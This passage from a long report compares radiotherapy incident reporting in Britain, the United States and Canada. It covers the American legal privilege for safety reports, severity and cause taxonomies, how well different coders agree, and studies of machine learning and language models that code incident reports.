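UKHSA has raised other possibilities. Its previous report, *Biennial radiotherapy error data analysis and learning report*, stressed that the rate measures reported errors rather than all errors that occurred, and suggested that staff shortages and burnout might be causing more errors. The later report repeats the concern about workload and mentions the new English platform, which may have affected the numbers in 2025. In its 2025 guidance, UKHSA advised clinics against using the number of reports as their only measure of safety culture and against treating a fall in reports as an improvement. Both warnings make sense,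 and they also limit what we can conclude from a rise.

### The voluntary and the statutory streams

The current regulations, from 2017, require British clinics to record and analyse accidental exposures and to notify an inspectorate of "significant" ones. The inspectorate in England is the Care Quality Commission, and the other three nations have their own. A clinic can also send the event to UKHSA as a voluntary Level 1 report, but it must still notify the inspectorate. When an inspectorate closes a case, it gives UKHSA an anonymous summary. UKHSA therefore gets some of the information from compulsory reports, although it has no power to punish clinics for what they report.

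For 2024 and 2025, UKHSA had 584 voluntary Level 1 reports and 534 usable summaries from the inspectorates. The difference does not show that clinics told UKHSA about 50 incidents that they hid from the regulator.

The two sets overlap to an unknown extent, since many incidents should appear in both. The inspectorates share only closed cases, so incidents still under investigation are missing from their set. The sets may also count incidents differently, because UKHSA asks for one report per patient, whereas a statutory case can cover many people. Between 2000 and 2006, 181 cases involved 338 patients. Clinics assign Level 1 themselves, using official guidance that changed in April 2023 and again in August 2024. UKHSA thinks the second change, to the rules on repeated exposures, helped reduce the share of Level 1 reports.

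The mix of errors also differs between the two sets. Mistakes in positioning the patient account for 50 of the voluntary reports but only 20 of the statutory cases, while errors in approving images account for 31 voluntary reports and 46 statutory cases. Because these differences partly cancel out, the gap of 50 between the totals understates how much the two sets differ. Some of the differences may come from coding, since two people can reasonably file the same event under different steps.

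The law visibly affects what clinics report voluntarily. Of the 59 providers, 58 sent at least one Level 1 report. A clinic that has already told the inspectorate reveals little more by telling UKHSA. Only 36 providers sent any Level 2 reports, which cover incidents just below the legal threshold, and the total was 193. Moderate incidents should be more common than the most serious ones, but clinics reported only a third as many. One explanation is that the legal threshold is now so low, at least for repeated images, that few events fall between it and Level 3. Another is that clinics grade doubtful cases as minor. UKHSA has suggested refining the definition. The low count matters because Level 2 is meant for events that could affect a patient's tumour control or side effects and that no regulator will hear about.

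### A trend across the whole country

Equipment or computer network failure rose from 10.3% of the contributory factors that clinics and UKHSA recorded in 2021 to 17.0% in 2025. This was not simply because other causes declined. The number of times it was recorded more than doubled, from about 1,260 to about 2,970, and slips and lapses also rose in number, though their share fell.

For an average provider, this is an increase from about 21 a year to about 50. A clinic might well notice that, but it would naturally blame its own ageing linac or its hospital's network. Only the combined figures show that the increase is national, which calls for a different response. UKHSA recommended that the steering group raise the matter with manufacturers and the relevant agencies. It also told clinics to report faults to the manufacturer and the device regulator, and to decide in advance how many faults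 should make them take a machine out of use.

The figures are less useful for finding the cause of the rise. UKHSA's bulletins had urged clinics to report equipment faults, so some of the rise may be a response to that advice. The taxonomy has no code for a machine's make or model, so nobody can tell from the codes whether one manufacturer's equipment is responsible. An analyst would have to search the written descriptions, where clinics may not have named the machine.

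There is less evidence that clinics act on the national findings than that UKHSA can identify them. UKHSA's best example concerns checks on a patient's diagnosis and the extent of the disease. In 2019 a growing share of Level 1 reports began with a failure at this step. In June 2020 UKHSA published a case study with recommended corrections, and the number of these reports fell in both the voluntary and the statutory data. UKHSA warned against assuming that the advice caused the fall. Clinics sent only 102 Level 1 reports in 2021, so a few events either way would change the share noticeably, and the fall coincided with the Covid-19 pandemic, which disrupted hospitals' work. UKHSA has said that future surveys may ask clinics whether they adopt its recommendations.

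In 2008 the Royal College of Radiologists identified copying data by hand as a weak point and advised centres to transfer it electronically. Data entry is clearly still a problem. In 2024 and 2025, 986 reports described events that began with inaccurate data entry, the third most common starting point.

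## RO-ILS, the American system with a legal shield

British clinics send their reports to UKHSA on a promise of confidentiality. American clinics wanted legal protection, because a lawyer for an injured patient can demand a hospital's documents before a trial, a process called discovery. Suppose a clinic investigated an overdose and wrote in a memo that nobody had supervised the planner. The patient's lawyer could ask for the memo and read it to a jury. If the clinic had also sent a copy to a shared database, the lawyer could look for it there too.

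The Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986 encouraged doctors to review each other's work, but it did not make those reviews privileged, which would have kept them out of court. According to The Federal Lawyer (2013), some courts concluded that Congress had in effect rejected such a privilege. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, published *To Err Is Human*, an influential report on medical errors. Congress responded with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which aimed at a "culture of safety" built on voluntary, confidential and non-punitive reporting, according to the American Health Law Association (2022).

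### What the 2005 Act protects

To get the protection, a clinic signs a contract with a **patient safety organization** (PSO), a body that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has listed as qualified to collect and analyse safety reports. Under the U.S. Code, a PSO's main activity must be improving patient safety. It needs qualified staff and contracts with more than one healthcare provider, and it must renew its certification every three years. Health insurers cannot be PSOs. HHS's Office of Inspector General counted 108 PSOs in 2023 (*The Patient Safety Organization Program*, 2025). They may be commercial companies, and the government does not pay for their work.

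The Act protects "patient safety work product", meaning the reports and analyses that a provider prepares for a PSO and sends to it, along with whatever the PSO produces from them. This material is privileged, so nobody can obtain it by subpoena, discovery or a freedom of information request, or use it as evidence in a lawsuit or a disciplinary hearing. It is also confidential, so the people who hold it may not pass it on, and the Act set a fine of up to $10,000 for each knowing or reckless disclosure that identifies a provider, patient or reporter.

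The legal protection has exceptions. A judge can allow the material in a criminal case after examining it in private, but only if it contains evidence of a crime and the court cannot reasonably get it elsewhere. A clinic can choose to show it to its accreditor or to the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. Anyone may share a version that doesn't identify anyone.

The Act also protects people who report. An employer may not dismiss someone or refuse them a promotion for reporting in good faith, and an employee treated this way can sue for reinstatement and back pay. The Act does not mention discipline for the mistake itself, so whether a planner is disciplined after reporting their own error still depends partly on the clinic's attitude.

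The table applies these rules to the earlier example of the planner who typed 220 monitor units instead of 200.

| Document | Does the Act shield it? |
|---|---|
| Treatment record showing 2.2 Gy a day | No, because it is an original patient record |
| Staff rota that the clinic keeps anyway | No, because it exists separately from the safety report |
| Analysis for the PSO, which concludes that nobody supervised the planner | Yes |
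| Record that the clinic reported the event to the PSO | Yes |
| Report that state law requires the clinic to file | No, because the clinic owes it to somebody else |

A clinic cannot protect the treatment record by sending the PSO a copy, and reporting to a PSO does not replace any other duty to report. States can require hospitals to report serious events, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reports of certain accidents with radioactive materials. After disputes over what the law protected, HHS issued guidance on these outside obligations in *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005* (2016). The resulting system resembles the British one, which has separate statutory and voluntary reports.

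### From one clinic to the whole country

The American Society for Radiation Oncology (ASTRO) launched the Radiation Oncology Incident Learning System (RO-ILS) at a congressional briefing on 19 June 2014, jointly with the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. ASTRO hired Clarity PSO, part of a company that manages liability risk for healthcare professionals, to run the reporting website and provide the legal protection. Enrolment takes four to six months, according to ASTRO, whereas ROSIS had asked new members only to fill in a form. Signing the contracts alone takes a median of about two months for private practices and four and a half for university clinics, mostly because of internal delays.

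In one published case, a typing error at a clinic gave the planning target volume, which is the tumour plus a safety margin, a density of zero. Planning software uses density to work out how much radiation tissue absorbs, so the error could have made the whole dose calculation wrong. Nobody noticed it until after the first treatment session.

Any staff member can report such an event through a login that the whole clinic shares, so the reporter can stay anonymous. The first form has fewer than 10 questions. An automatic message then alerts staff whom the clinic has chosen as reviewers, and they investigate and fill in a longer form. They record where in the process the event began, where somebody found it and how serious it was. The longer form's data fields were developed from a consensus that American physicists published in 2012.

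At this stage the event exists only in the clinic's own database. On the longer form, the reviewer also chooses whether to report the event to the PSO, and "yes" is selected by default. If the reviewer doesn't change it, a copy goes to the national database and is updated when the clinic corrects its local version. Sending an analysis to the PSO also helps the analysis qualify as patient safety work product, which gives clinics that want the legal protection a reason to share.

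A council of 12 radiotherapy professionals, who receive an honorarium, analyses the national reports. Clarity removes the fields for the clinic's name, location and dates before the council sees a report. The council could not keep reading every report, so in 2019 it introduced automatic triage, which ASTRO's *First Five Years of Experience* (2020) describes. Members read every report in which a patient received radiation other than as intended, about 10% of the total. They read other reports only if the clinic rated the event moderate or severe, the event involved equipment, the patient needed a new plan, or the error arose early and staff caught it late. The last rule is good because it finds errors that got past several safety barriers.

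No council member individually reads the remaining 55%, although these reports still count in the statistics. The triage relies entirely on the clinic's answers. UKHSA often has to correct British clinics' codes, and American clinics probably make similar mistakes. A report of a serious near miss could therefore go unread if the clinic answered incorrectly.

When the council needs more detail, Clarity can put it in touch with the clinic, which can stay anonymous even on a conference call. The researchers who studied SAFRON's reports had no way to ask clinics follow-up questions. In the zero-density case, the council's published advice included "forcing functions", which prevent treatment from starting until someone has done a required check.

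Another case study gives a detailed account without naming anyone. In *Oops, We Did It Again*, Tomlinson (2025) described a patient who was to have 78 radioactive seeds implanted in the prostate. The ultrasound probe was not inserted far enough to show the gland, and 63 of the seeds ended up just below it. Under the plan, 90% of the prostate would have received at least 104.8% of the prescribed dose, but the actual figure was 26.26%. Much of the tissue below the prostate received over 100 Gy. The council suggested that a second person, such as a physicist who can read ultrasound, confirm the image during the procedure. An error this large would probably also have gone to a regulator, but a regulator's file may not reach staff at another clinic who are about to perform the same operation.

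By July 2025 the council and staff had published 22 case studies, 9 themed reports, 1 urgent safety notice and regular statistics, all of which anyone can read on ASTRO's website. But clinics cannot search the reports behind them to see what went wrong elsewhere before adopting a new technique. The IAEA recommends that clinics use SAFRON in this way. RO-ILS has published about one case study for every 2,100 reports, so other clinics see most reports only as part of the statistics.

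### How much clinics report

The program has grown steadily. The first row below comes from Imaging Technology News (2016), the second from ASTRO's five-year review, the third from ASTRO's *RO-ILS Celebrates 10 Years*, and the last from Tomlinson.

| Date | Facilities | Events in the national database |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 224 | nearly 2,500 |
| End of 2019 | 514 | more than 12,000 |
| June 2024 | more than 850 | more than 37,000 |
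| July 2025 | more than 780 | more than 45,942 |

The number of facilities may have fallen after 2024 only because the earlier figure included every facility that had ever enrolled. The 780 are about 31% of American radiotherapy facilities.

The first-decade totals work out to about 44 events per facility, or 4.4 a year, but this underestimates current reporting because most facilities joined partway through. In 2019, clinics sent an average of 961 events a quarter, or about 7.5 a year for each of the 514 facilities. In the first half of 2024, Clarity PSO's *Aggregate Data Report* put the database's total at 38,232 events. By July 2025 the total had grown by about 7,700, or between 7 and 10 events a year for each facility. The rate per facility has therefore hardly changed since 2019, and most of the growth must have come from new members.

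British providers average 219 reports a year. The comparison is a little unfair, since a British provider may run several sites and many American facilities are small satellites of a larger practice. But even an American practice with 2.4 facilities, the average in 2019, would send about 20 reports a year, roughly a tenth of the British figure. Of the 38,232 events, 15,619 (41%) were "operational/process improvement" events, such as scheduling problems and late paperwork, rather than safety events.

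The averages also hide large differences between clinics. Tomlinson examined 82 events involving radioactive drugs that 36 facilities had reported. Four facilities reported about half of the events, and 25 reported one each. Radioactive drugs are a small part of radiotherapy and some clinics rarely use them, so the imbalance may be smaller for other treatments.

Part of the shortfall arises inside the clinic. An event can go to the national database only after a reviewer completes a longer form, and during the first five years reviewers did this for only 61% of the events that staff had entered. If clinics had sent on every event they reviewed, 12,000 national reports would have come from almost 20,000 local ones, and about 7,700 would have stopped at the clinic. ASTRO responded by raising the limit on reviewers from two per practice to 10 per facility and by making two questions about the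 patient optional.

Incentives probably matter too. Clinics can earn credit in a Medicare payment scheme for taking part in a PSO, but according to the five-year review, they only have to declare that they take part. A clinic can therefore benefit from enrolling without reporting much. Beginning in 2026, according to ASTRO, clinics also have to pay an annual fee for RO-ILS, which used to be free.

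Some clinics may also doubt the shield. In interviews for the Inspector General's report, which covered hospital care in general, some hospitals said they did not trust the privilege to hold in a lawsuit. State courts have interpreted it in different ways, and state inspectors have asked for protected documents. Some hospitals avoid PSOs for this reason. ASTRO has said that no court challenge had concerned RO-ILS data, which is reassuring but leaves the shield untested in court for radiotherapy. British clinics report far more without a comparable privilege. This suggests that a legal shield removes one obstacle to reporting but leaves others, such as the extra work, though American clinics may still need one because they face a different legal system.

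### What the reports revealed

ASTRO's five-year review found that events in which a patient received radiation other than as intended fell from 16% of reports in 2017 to 9% in 2019, and suggested that changes in clinical practice may have made treatment safer. But the average number of reports per quarter rose from 513 to 961 over the same period. That works out to about 82 such incidents a quarter in 2017 and 86 in 2019, so the percentage fell because clinics reported many more events of other kinds. More clinics were participating by 2019, so incidents per clinic did fall, but either safer treatment or less complete reporting could explain that.

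The program's most useful study set aside the question of rates and examined how errors reach patients. Ezzell and colleagues (2018), in *Common error pathways seen in the RO-ILS data*, started with 2,344 reports and reread the 396 that the council had judged most important. They gave each one up to three keywords and looked for patterns. Of the 396 events, 173 (44%) fell into three types:

| Type of error | Events |
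|---|---|
| A doctor approved a plan that had something wrong with it | 99 |
| Staff at the treatment machine received wrong instructions for a shift | 40 |
| Staff at the treatment machine made the wrong shift | 34 |

A shift is the distance staff move the patient from the skin marks to the correct treatment position. For each type, the researchers drew a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the bad outcome and branches back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. A clinic can compare the tree with its own procedures and look for branches that no check covers.

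In 64 of the 99 problematic plans, the physician had prescribed the wrong target or dosing pattern. Comparing the plan with the prescription cannot catch this error, because the two match. Someone, usually another physician, has to question the prescription itself. That is harder to arrange than a second calculation, and it may be awkward for a junior colleague.

Of the 173 events, 76 (44%) led to incorrect treatment. The researchers had chosen reports that were already serious, so this percentage does not show how often such errors reach patients. Radiation therapists, the American term for the radiographers who deliver treatment, found 76 of the 173 events, and physicists found 45. In five cases staff discovered the problem because the patient asked a question.

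A later shift in where events begin is harder to interpret. In the third quarter of 2017, events most often began in treatment planning, which accounted for 32% of that quarter's reports and 28% of all reports up to then (Clarity PSO, 2018). The national figures then held fairly steady until 2021, when the pattern changed. In *2021 Safety Error Reporting Trends* (2022), ASTRO called the change "striking" and asked whether it was noise or a cause for concern. Treatment delivery, which includes the images taken to position the patient, has since become the most common starting point. It still ranked first in Clarity PSO's figures for late 2022 and the first half of 2024, so the change was probably not random.

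The newer American pattern could still come from a change in who reports. Some large practices had dropped their own systems and moved to RO-ILS before 2020, and a few busy clinics can shift the national figures when most report so little. The pattern could also come from real changes in treatment. In the British scheme, too, more events begin at the treatment machine than anywhere else, which makes the American pattern more believable. Clarity knows which clinic sent each report, so it could test the first explanation, without revealing any names, by comparing only the clinics that reported regularly both before and after 2021.

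### Does the shield hide too much?

Patient advocates told the Inspector General that some hospitals may use the privilege to avoid accountability. A hospital could report an event to a PSO solely to keep it from the patient and family. The Inspector General did not establish whether this happens, but HHS had already warned of related abuses in 2016. Some providers kept legally required records only inside the protected system, then refused to release them. Others destroyed an original and claimed that the remaining copy was privileged, according to Fierce Healthcare's *HHS clarifies Patient Safety Quality Improvement Act requirements*. The HHS guidance stated that providers could not use the Act to stop patients from getting records of their care, as HealthExec reported.

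The main reply is that the Act keeps the underlying facts available. A patient can still obtain the treatment record, and a regulator can still demand anything the law entitles it to. The privilege covers an analysis that a cautious clinic might otherwise never write, and the public gets the lessons from it. Proposed safe harbours for AI developers would offer the same bargain. There is also a good argument against publishing each clinic's reports. ASTRO's *RO-ILS Participation* associates more reporting, and especially more near misses per incident, with safer practices, so a public ranking by number of reports would make the most open clinics look the most dangerous.

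The reply is convincing for a patient who already suspects an error. It is weaker in radiotherapy, where patients cannot feel the beam and may have no reason to ask for their records. They depend on the clinic to tell them or on mandatory reporting to reveal the error, and neither is certain. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* raised concerns that hospitals do not consistently follow federal and state reporting rules. A related OIG study found that hospitals' own systems had missed 49% of the events that harmed patients. Those findings cover hospitals in general. Radiotherapy may do better because its electronic records are detailed.

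The Act also gives patients no part in the reporting system, and most of the five PSOs that the Inspector General interviewed did not accept reports from them. Patients' questions uncovered five of the errors that Ezzell and colleagues studied, so excluding patients loses a small source of information. HHS OIG recorded in March 2026 that the government had acted on its recommendation to promote ways of involving patients and families. Patients could submit reports without the clinic having to reveal its own analysis. A firm duty to tell patients about errors in their treatment would not require that either, and it would answer most of the objection.

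## Classification schemes in North America

Ezzell and colleagues could find patterns in American reports only by rereading hundreds of them and attaching their own keywords. Analysts can skip much of that work if clinics describe similar events in the same way. To do that, clinics need a taxonomy, which is a fixed set of codes for what happened, where in the process it happened, how severe it was and why it happened.

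Suppose three clinics each plan a treatment on an outdated scan. If one records a "wrong image", another a "planning error" and another a "physics catch", nobody counting those reports would see a pattern. With a shared code, an event that each of 500 clinics sees once in five years appears about 100 times a year in the national figures, often enough to study. Canada had this problem before it built a national registry. Many of its radiotherapy programmes had their own reporting systems, but these collected different information and defined it differently, according to the Canadian Partnership for Quality Radiotherapy's *The National System for Incident Reporting And System Learning in Radiation Therapy* (2019).

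### The 2012 consensus

The American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) convened a panel from all the major radiation oncology organisations in North America to write common standards. The result, *Consensus recommendations for incident learning database structures* (Ford, Fong de Los Santos and colleagues, 2012), covers definitions, process maps, severity scales, causes and data fields. The recommendations shaped RO-ILS. *Automatic Incident Triage in Radiation Oncology Incident Learning System* (Syed, Sleeman and colleagues, 2020) describes another system shaped by the recommendations, which serves the 40 radiotherapy facilities of the Veterans Health Administration, the agency that treats US military veterans.

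A process map lists the steps of treatment in order, so that a clinic can record exactly where an error began and where someone found it. The panel identified 91 steps for external beam treatment and 88 for brachytherapy, in which staff place a radioactive source inside or beside the tumour. It also marked the steps that serve as safety barriers, which earlier maps had not done.

The panel defined "incident" to include near misses, whereas British clinics treat the two as separate categories. Anyone comparing American and British incident counts has to check what each includes.

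For severity the panel recommended a ten-level scale of medical harm, with a zero for events that would do none. Some neighbouring levels share a description, as Ezzell, in *Severity Metrics*, a set of teaching slides, set out:

| Score | Actual or predicted harm |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Temporary side effects that need no treatment |
| 2 | Temporary side effects that need treatment |
| 3–4 | Temporary side effects that need major treatment or a hospital stay |
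| 5–6 | Permanent side effects of the milder grades |
| 7 | Permanent side effects of the more severe grades |
| 8–9 | Danger to life, or a tumour that may return because of an underdose |
| 10 | Premature death |

A separate scale measures the dose error as a percentage of the total prescription, in five bands: under 5%, 5% to 10%, 10% to 25%, 25% to 100%, and more than 100%. Staff can usually calculate the dose error at once, while the harm may take months to appear, so it makes sense to record both. The dose scale can miss serious errors, though. *Implementation of Incident Learning in the Safety and Quality Management of Radiotherapy* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) describes a near miss at its authors' Beijing clinic, which had adopted the 2012 scheme. An oncologist prescribed 60 Gy in 30 fractions of 2 Gy, and the planner prepared 200 fractions of 0.3 Gy. The total is still 60 Gy,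 so the dose error is zero, but the clinic judged that the effect on the patient would have been severe.

Under the 2012 scheme, coders score a near miss by the harm it would have done if it had reached the patient. A Toronto hospital that analysed 1,063 events had instead scored all its near misses as zero. Ezzell considered zero reasonable for a clinic that wants to describe what has happened to its patients, but not for one that wants to know how its process could fail. In his example, which he scored as life-threatening, staff scan the right breast of a patient whose cancer is in the left, and somebody notices at the planning stage.

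The last part of the scheme is a list of causes. Spraker, Fain and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of near-miss and adverse events in radiation oncology*, tested the list on 300 randomly chosen reports, 200 from one institution and 100 from SAFRON. Three raters looked for all the causes in the reports. Every event had more than one cause, and the median was seven. Four causes were missing from the list, including linac failure, which is an awkward omission given how much equipment failure has grown in the British figures.

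The most common categories of cause were similar in low-risk and high-risk events. This somewhat supports the assumption that minor and serious events share causes, although the raters judged causes from written reports without investigating the events. Poor human factors engineering, meaning equipment or forms whose design makes mistakes more likely, was the only cause found more often in the institution's high-risk events.

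The wording of a list of causes can also discourage staff from reporting. In Beijing, investigators attributed 19 of 33 reports to "negligence", more than to any other cause, while the department was advertising a no-blame policy. In Britain, many of those events would probably be classified as slips or lapses, which are less alarming terms for the staff involved.

### Canada's registry

The Canadian Partnership for Quality Radiotherapy and the Canadian Institute for Health Information built the National System for Incident Reporting in Radiation Treatment (NSIR-RT). They reviewed existing schemes, including AAPM's, and drafted a list of fields. Then 27 specialists from across the professions rated each field as mandatory, optional or of no value, and met in Quebec City in January 2014 to settle their differences. The developers then had 32 experts classify the same 20 sample incidents to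 see where the codes needed adjusting (Kildea, 2017, *Development and refinement of the canadian national system for incident reporting*).

The piloted version had 37 data elements, each with a menu of options. Besides actual incidents and near misses, it had a category called "reportable circumstance" for hazards that had not yet involved a patient, such as two scans with identical labels.

From September 2015 to October 2016, 22 centres, almost half of those in Canada, reported nearly 1,100 incidents. They averaged about 50 each in just over a year, several times the rate of the average RO-ILS facility in 2019. Centres that volunteer for a pilot are probably more willing to report than most, but nearly all Canadian centres had adopted the scheme by 2021.

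The developers checked that their categories broadly matched American and European ones, but the severity scales differ. AAPM measures a dose error against the total prescription, while NSIR-RT measures it against the planned dose to the affected organ or tumour. Suppose the prescription is 60 Gy, the plan allows 10 Gy to the spinal cord, and the cord receives 15 Gy. The extra 5 Gy is 8% of the prescription, which puts it in AAPM's second-lowest band. It is also 50% more than planned for the cord, and NSIR-RT classes errors of 25% or more as severe. Anyone merging the two databases would have to recalculate the grades from the original doses.

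### One near miss, coded

An invented case shows what the codes record. A patient with throat cancer has a planning scan, loses weight, and a week later has another scan in a new mask. The prescription is 60 Gy in 30 fractions. The planner prepares a plan on the old scan by mistake, and the oncologist approves it. Before treatment begins, a physicist checking the plan notices that the scan is older than the mask and works out that part of the tumour would have received only 48 Gy.

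| Field | Entry under the 2012 scheme | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Near miss | The patient received no radiation from this plan |
| Actual harm | 0 | Staff made a new plan before treatment began |
| Potential dose error | 5–6 | 12 Gy is 20% of the prescription |
| Potential medical harm | 8–9 | The tumour might have returned |
| Step of origin | Treatment planning | The planner chose the wrong scan |
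| Step of detection | Physicist's plan check | This step is a safety barrier |
| Causes | A slip, no written rule for archiving old scans, and confusing labels | Each made the mistake more likely |

In Britain the same event would be a Level 4 good catch, a level that doesn't grade how bad the result could have been.

The two potential scores are the least certain entries. Coders have to imagine that the error reached the patient and decide for how long. If radiographers had noticed the mismatch on images taken after the first fraction, the tumour would have received 0.4 Gy too little, or 0.7% of the prescription, which falls in the lowest band. Yang and colleagues found near misses hard to score because a coder has to guess what would have happened several steps later. Whoever grades an AI agent's blocked action will have the same difficulty.

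### What origin and detection reveal together

A clinic can use the step of origin to decide where to try to prevent an error, and the step of detection to see which check worked. With both, it can list every barrier the error got past. In the invented case this was the oncologist's approval. If a clinic collects ten such reports, all of them approved by an oncologist and caught by a physicist, it knows that approval does little to catch wrong scans and that patient safety has depended mostly on one later check.

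The Beijing clinic reported a real case of this kind, in which staff twice recorded a patient on the CT scanner as lying head first when the patient was lying feet first, much like the MRI mistake that ICRP had described. A senior physicist checked every plan after the oncologist had approved it, yet both errors got as far as the imaging that staff do to confirm the patient's position before treatment. Checks on the plan probably missed the problem because a plan made on a reversed scan agrees with that scan, whereas imaging before treatment compares the plan with the actual patient.

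The clinic also found that 25 of its 33 events had begun in planning. Yang and colleagues noted that the 2012 map had no barrier between the prescription and the physicist's review of the finished plan. They recommended adding barriers there, partly because a planner who learns of a mistake at the end has to redo the work.

Researchers can use the same method to compare standard checks. A team from Johns Hopkins University and Washington University gathered about 4,000 near misses from 2008 to 2010 to find out which of more than a dozen routine checks were effective, a question nobody had studied systematically. The team concluded that a combination of familiar procedures could prevent most errors that harm patients, according to Health Imaging's *Five steps to safer radiation therapy*. Yang's team cited an American finding that the physicist's review was the most effective check before treatment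 and could find about 60% of errors.

These two codes can't distinguish a check that staff performed badly from one that they skipped. A clinic needs to know which happened, because it would retrain staff who performed a check badly but find out why staff who skipped one were short of time. SAFRON's extra questions about which barriers failed come closer to making this distinction.

### Agreement between coders

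A shared code is only useful if different people choose it for the same event. AuntMinnie's *New taxonomy could improve rad therapy incident reporting* describes how Canadian researchers tested an earlier taxonomy on 246 reports from their own hospital, then asked two radiation therapists at different sites to classify the same sample incidents. After some revisions, the two agreed well. But both were responsible for incident reporting at their clinics, so this was a fairly easy test.

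Agreement is much lower when ordinary staff grade severity. At the University of Washington, employees scored 59 reports from 0 to 4. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.376, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Their scores also varied with their profession and with whether they took part in quality meetings. *Automated Triaging and Transfer Learning of Incident Learning Safety Reports* (Beidler, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which used the same department's reports, describes one that is hard to grade. It recorded only that a patient had the wrong headrest for one fraction and was poorly positioned as a result. Because it left out the part of the body and the number of fractions, a reader can't tell whether it deserves a 2 or a 3, which was the boundary between low and high severity in that study.

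Some apparent disagreement about codes comes from missing information. A better scale wouldn't help a coder who doesn't know how many fractions the patient was due to have.

### What to put in the description

Reporters can use the written description to supply the missing facts and any causes that aren't on the list. *AAPM task group report 288* (Thomadsen, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) recommends a synopsis of one or two sentences, followed by a chronological account. Its suggested headings cover what each person did, by role, the circumstances beforehand, how someone discovered the problem, the equipment involved, how staff recovered, the time between responses, and how the event affected people.

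The task group also listed what to leave out: information about the patient's health, blame, conjecture, unexplained abbreviations and any analysis of causes. Omitting causes makes sense even though the report's purpose is to find them, because the person who reports an event seldom knows all of them. A confident guess in the first sentence can also lead an investigator to stop looking.

A poor description of the wrong-scan event would be "Dosi careless, used old CT, MD missed it." It blames two people and gives no sequence of events. A better one would record that the planner used a scan taken a week before the patient's new mask, that the oncologist approved the plan, and that a physicist found the mismatch the next day by comparing dates. Staff at another clinic could then check whether their own physicists compare those dates.

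### Language models as coders

Computers can now do part of the work of turning the description into codes. *Natural language processing and machine learning to assist radiation oncology incident learning* (Mathew, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes conventional machine learning models trained on Canadian reports. The models rank the possible codes from most to least likely, and a human investigator picks one. The paper compares this ranking with a simple list that always puts the most common codes first.

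| Field | Options | Average position of the right code, model | Average position, commonest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process step | 8 | 1.48 | 2.20 |
| Type of problem | 16 | 1.73 | 2.74 |
| Contributing factors | 25 | 2.66 | 4.75 |

The model always did better than the simple list, but its suggestions got worse as the number of options grew. The test was also lenient for contributing factors, since a report could have several correct codes and the researchers counted whichever ranked highest.

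Language models can choose a code directly. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Incident Learning System*, Jinia, Chapman and colleagues trained Llama 3.1, an openly available model, on 1,241 invented incidents to sort events by the human and organisational failures behind them. Training raised its accuracy on other invented incidents from 53% to 80%. They then ran it on 350 real incidents from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Two experts agreed with 79% of its classifications and were unsure about 10% because the reports held too little information. The model took 31 minutes, while human review took more than 10 hours. Since the experts were reviewing the model's answers, they may have accepted some they would not have chosen themselves. Still, UKHSA's specialists left about 81% of British clinics' coded reports unchanged, so a model that is right about 80% of the time may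 not be far behind ordinary human coders.

Finding causes is harder than choosing a category. In *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026) gave four language models the background sections of 19 published RO-ILS case studies and compared their analyses with the expert council's. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 80% of the causes the council had listed. Only 70% of the causes it proposed were on the council's lists, but physicists judged 92% of all it proposed to be correct, so the council's lists were probably incomplete. Gemini invented or misstated something in 11% of its analyses, and the worst model, o3, did so in 61%. The physicists thought most of these errors were minor.

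One event was a routine alert with no failure behind it. Three of the models explained its causes anyway, and the fourth produced no analysis, which the physicists considered the right response. A model that always finds a cause will fill a reporting system's database with made-up ones.

These cases were also easier than real reports, because experts had edited them and the models may have seen them in training. But all four models date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones would probably do better. The same Miami group has since used a language model to code 254 of its own incidents (Wang, Najad-Davarani and colleagues, *Quantitative Risk Assessment in Radiation Oncology via LLM-Powered Root Cause Analysis*, 2025).

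A model trained on one clinic's reports may fail on reports from elsewhere. Beidler and colleagues trained two models to pick out serious events, using 7,094 reports from the University of Washington. They measured success on a scale where 1 means the model always ranks a serious report above a minor one and 0.5 is no better than chance. Both models scored about 0.8 on the university's reports. On reports from SAFRON, one scored 0.56 and the other 0.42. The better one reached 0.78 after further training on SAFRON reports.

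Even then, the model was more useful for sorting reports than for deciding which to ignore. When the researchers set it to flag half of 115 SAFRON reports, it missed 8 of the 39 serious ones. When they set it to flag a fifth, it missed 21. They also thought it unlikely that American clinics could share a single model, partly because of the legal protection that surrounds their reports. That protection encourages clinics to report, but it may also make it harder to automate the reading of those reports.

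### Detail against completion

Every extra field makes a database more useful if people fill it in, but often they don't. RO-ILS shortened the 2012 dose scale by merging two of its bands, and Ezzell found that most of its early reports still had no severity scores. Of the 1,684 SAFRON reports that Beidler's team obtained, only 571 had a severity grade. The Canadian investigators who coded Mathew's reports recorded an average of two contributing factors, whereas Spraker's raters found a median of seven. The two groups used different lists of factors and coded different reports, but busy staff probably also stop sooner than researchers do.

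A Montreal clinic tried to keep the detail without discouraging reporters. *Development and implementation of a radiation therapy incident learning system* (Montgomery, Fava and colleagues, 2017) describes software in which the first report has only a few fields and a short description. An investigator adds the NSIR-RT codes later. Buttons copy the prescribed dose, number of fractions and treatment technique from the patient's record, and templates fill in the codes for common problems. These features eased investigators' concerns about how long coding took.

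Staff reported 240 incidents in 2016, and investigators eventually completed investigations of 83% of them. Reports jumped in November, after radiation therapists switched from paper forms to computer reporting, but fell back to about the earlier level in December. The longer record is more convincing, with 1,587 reports collected by the end of 2020, about 26 a month, or one for every 12 or 13 new patients.

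Separating the report from the coding shifts the burden to the investigator, which can create a different bottleneck. This happened in RO-ILS, where the longer forms went unfinished. Suggested codes would probably help most at this stage, with an investigator confirming each one.

Someone who was there still has to fill in some fields. In Montreal, the field for who detected the event was optional, and it was empty in 33% of reports. It was empty or unclear in 21% of reports in Canada's national system and 53% of those in RO-ILS. Montgomery and colleagues recommended making the field compulsory because it takes almost no time to complete and the menu already includes "Unknown".

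## What single hospital departments learned from their own reports

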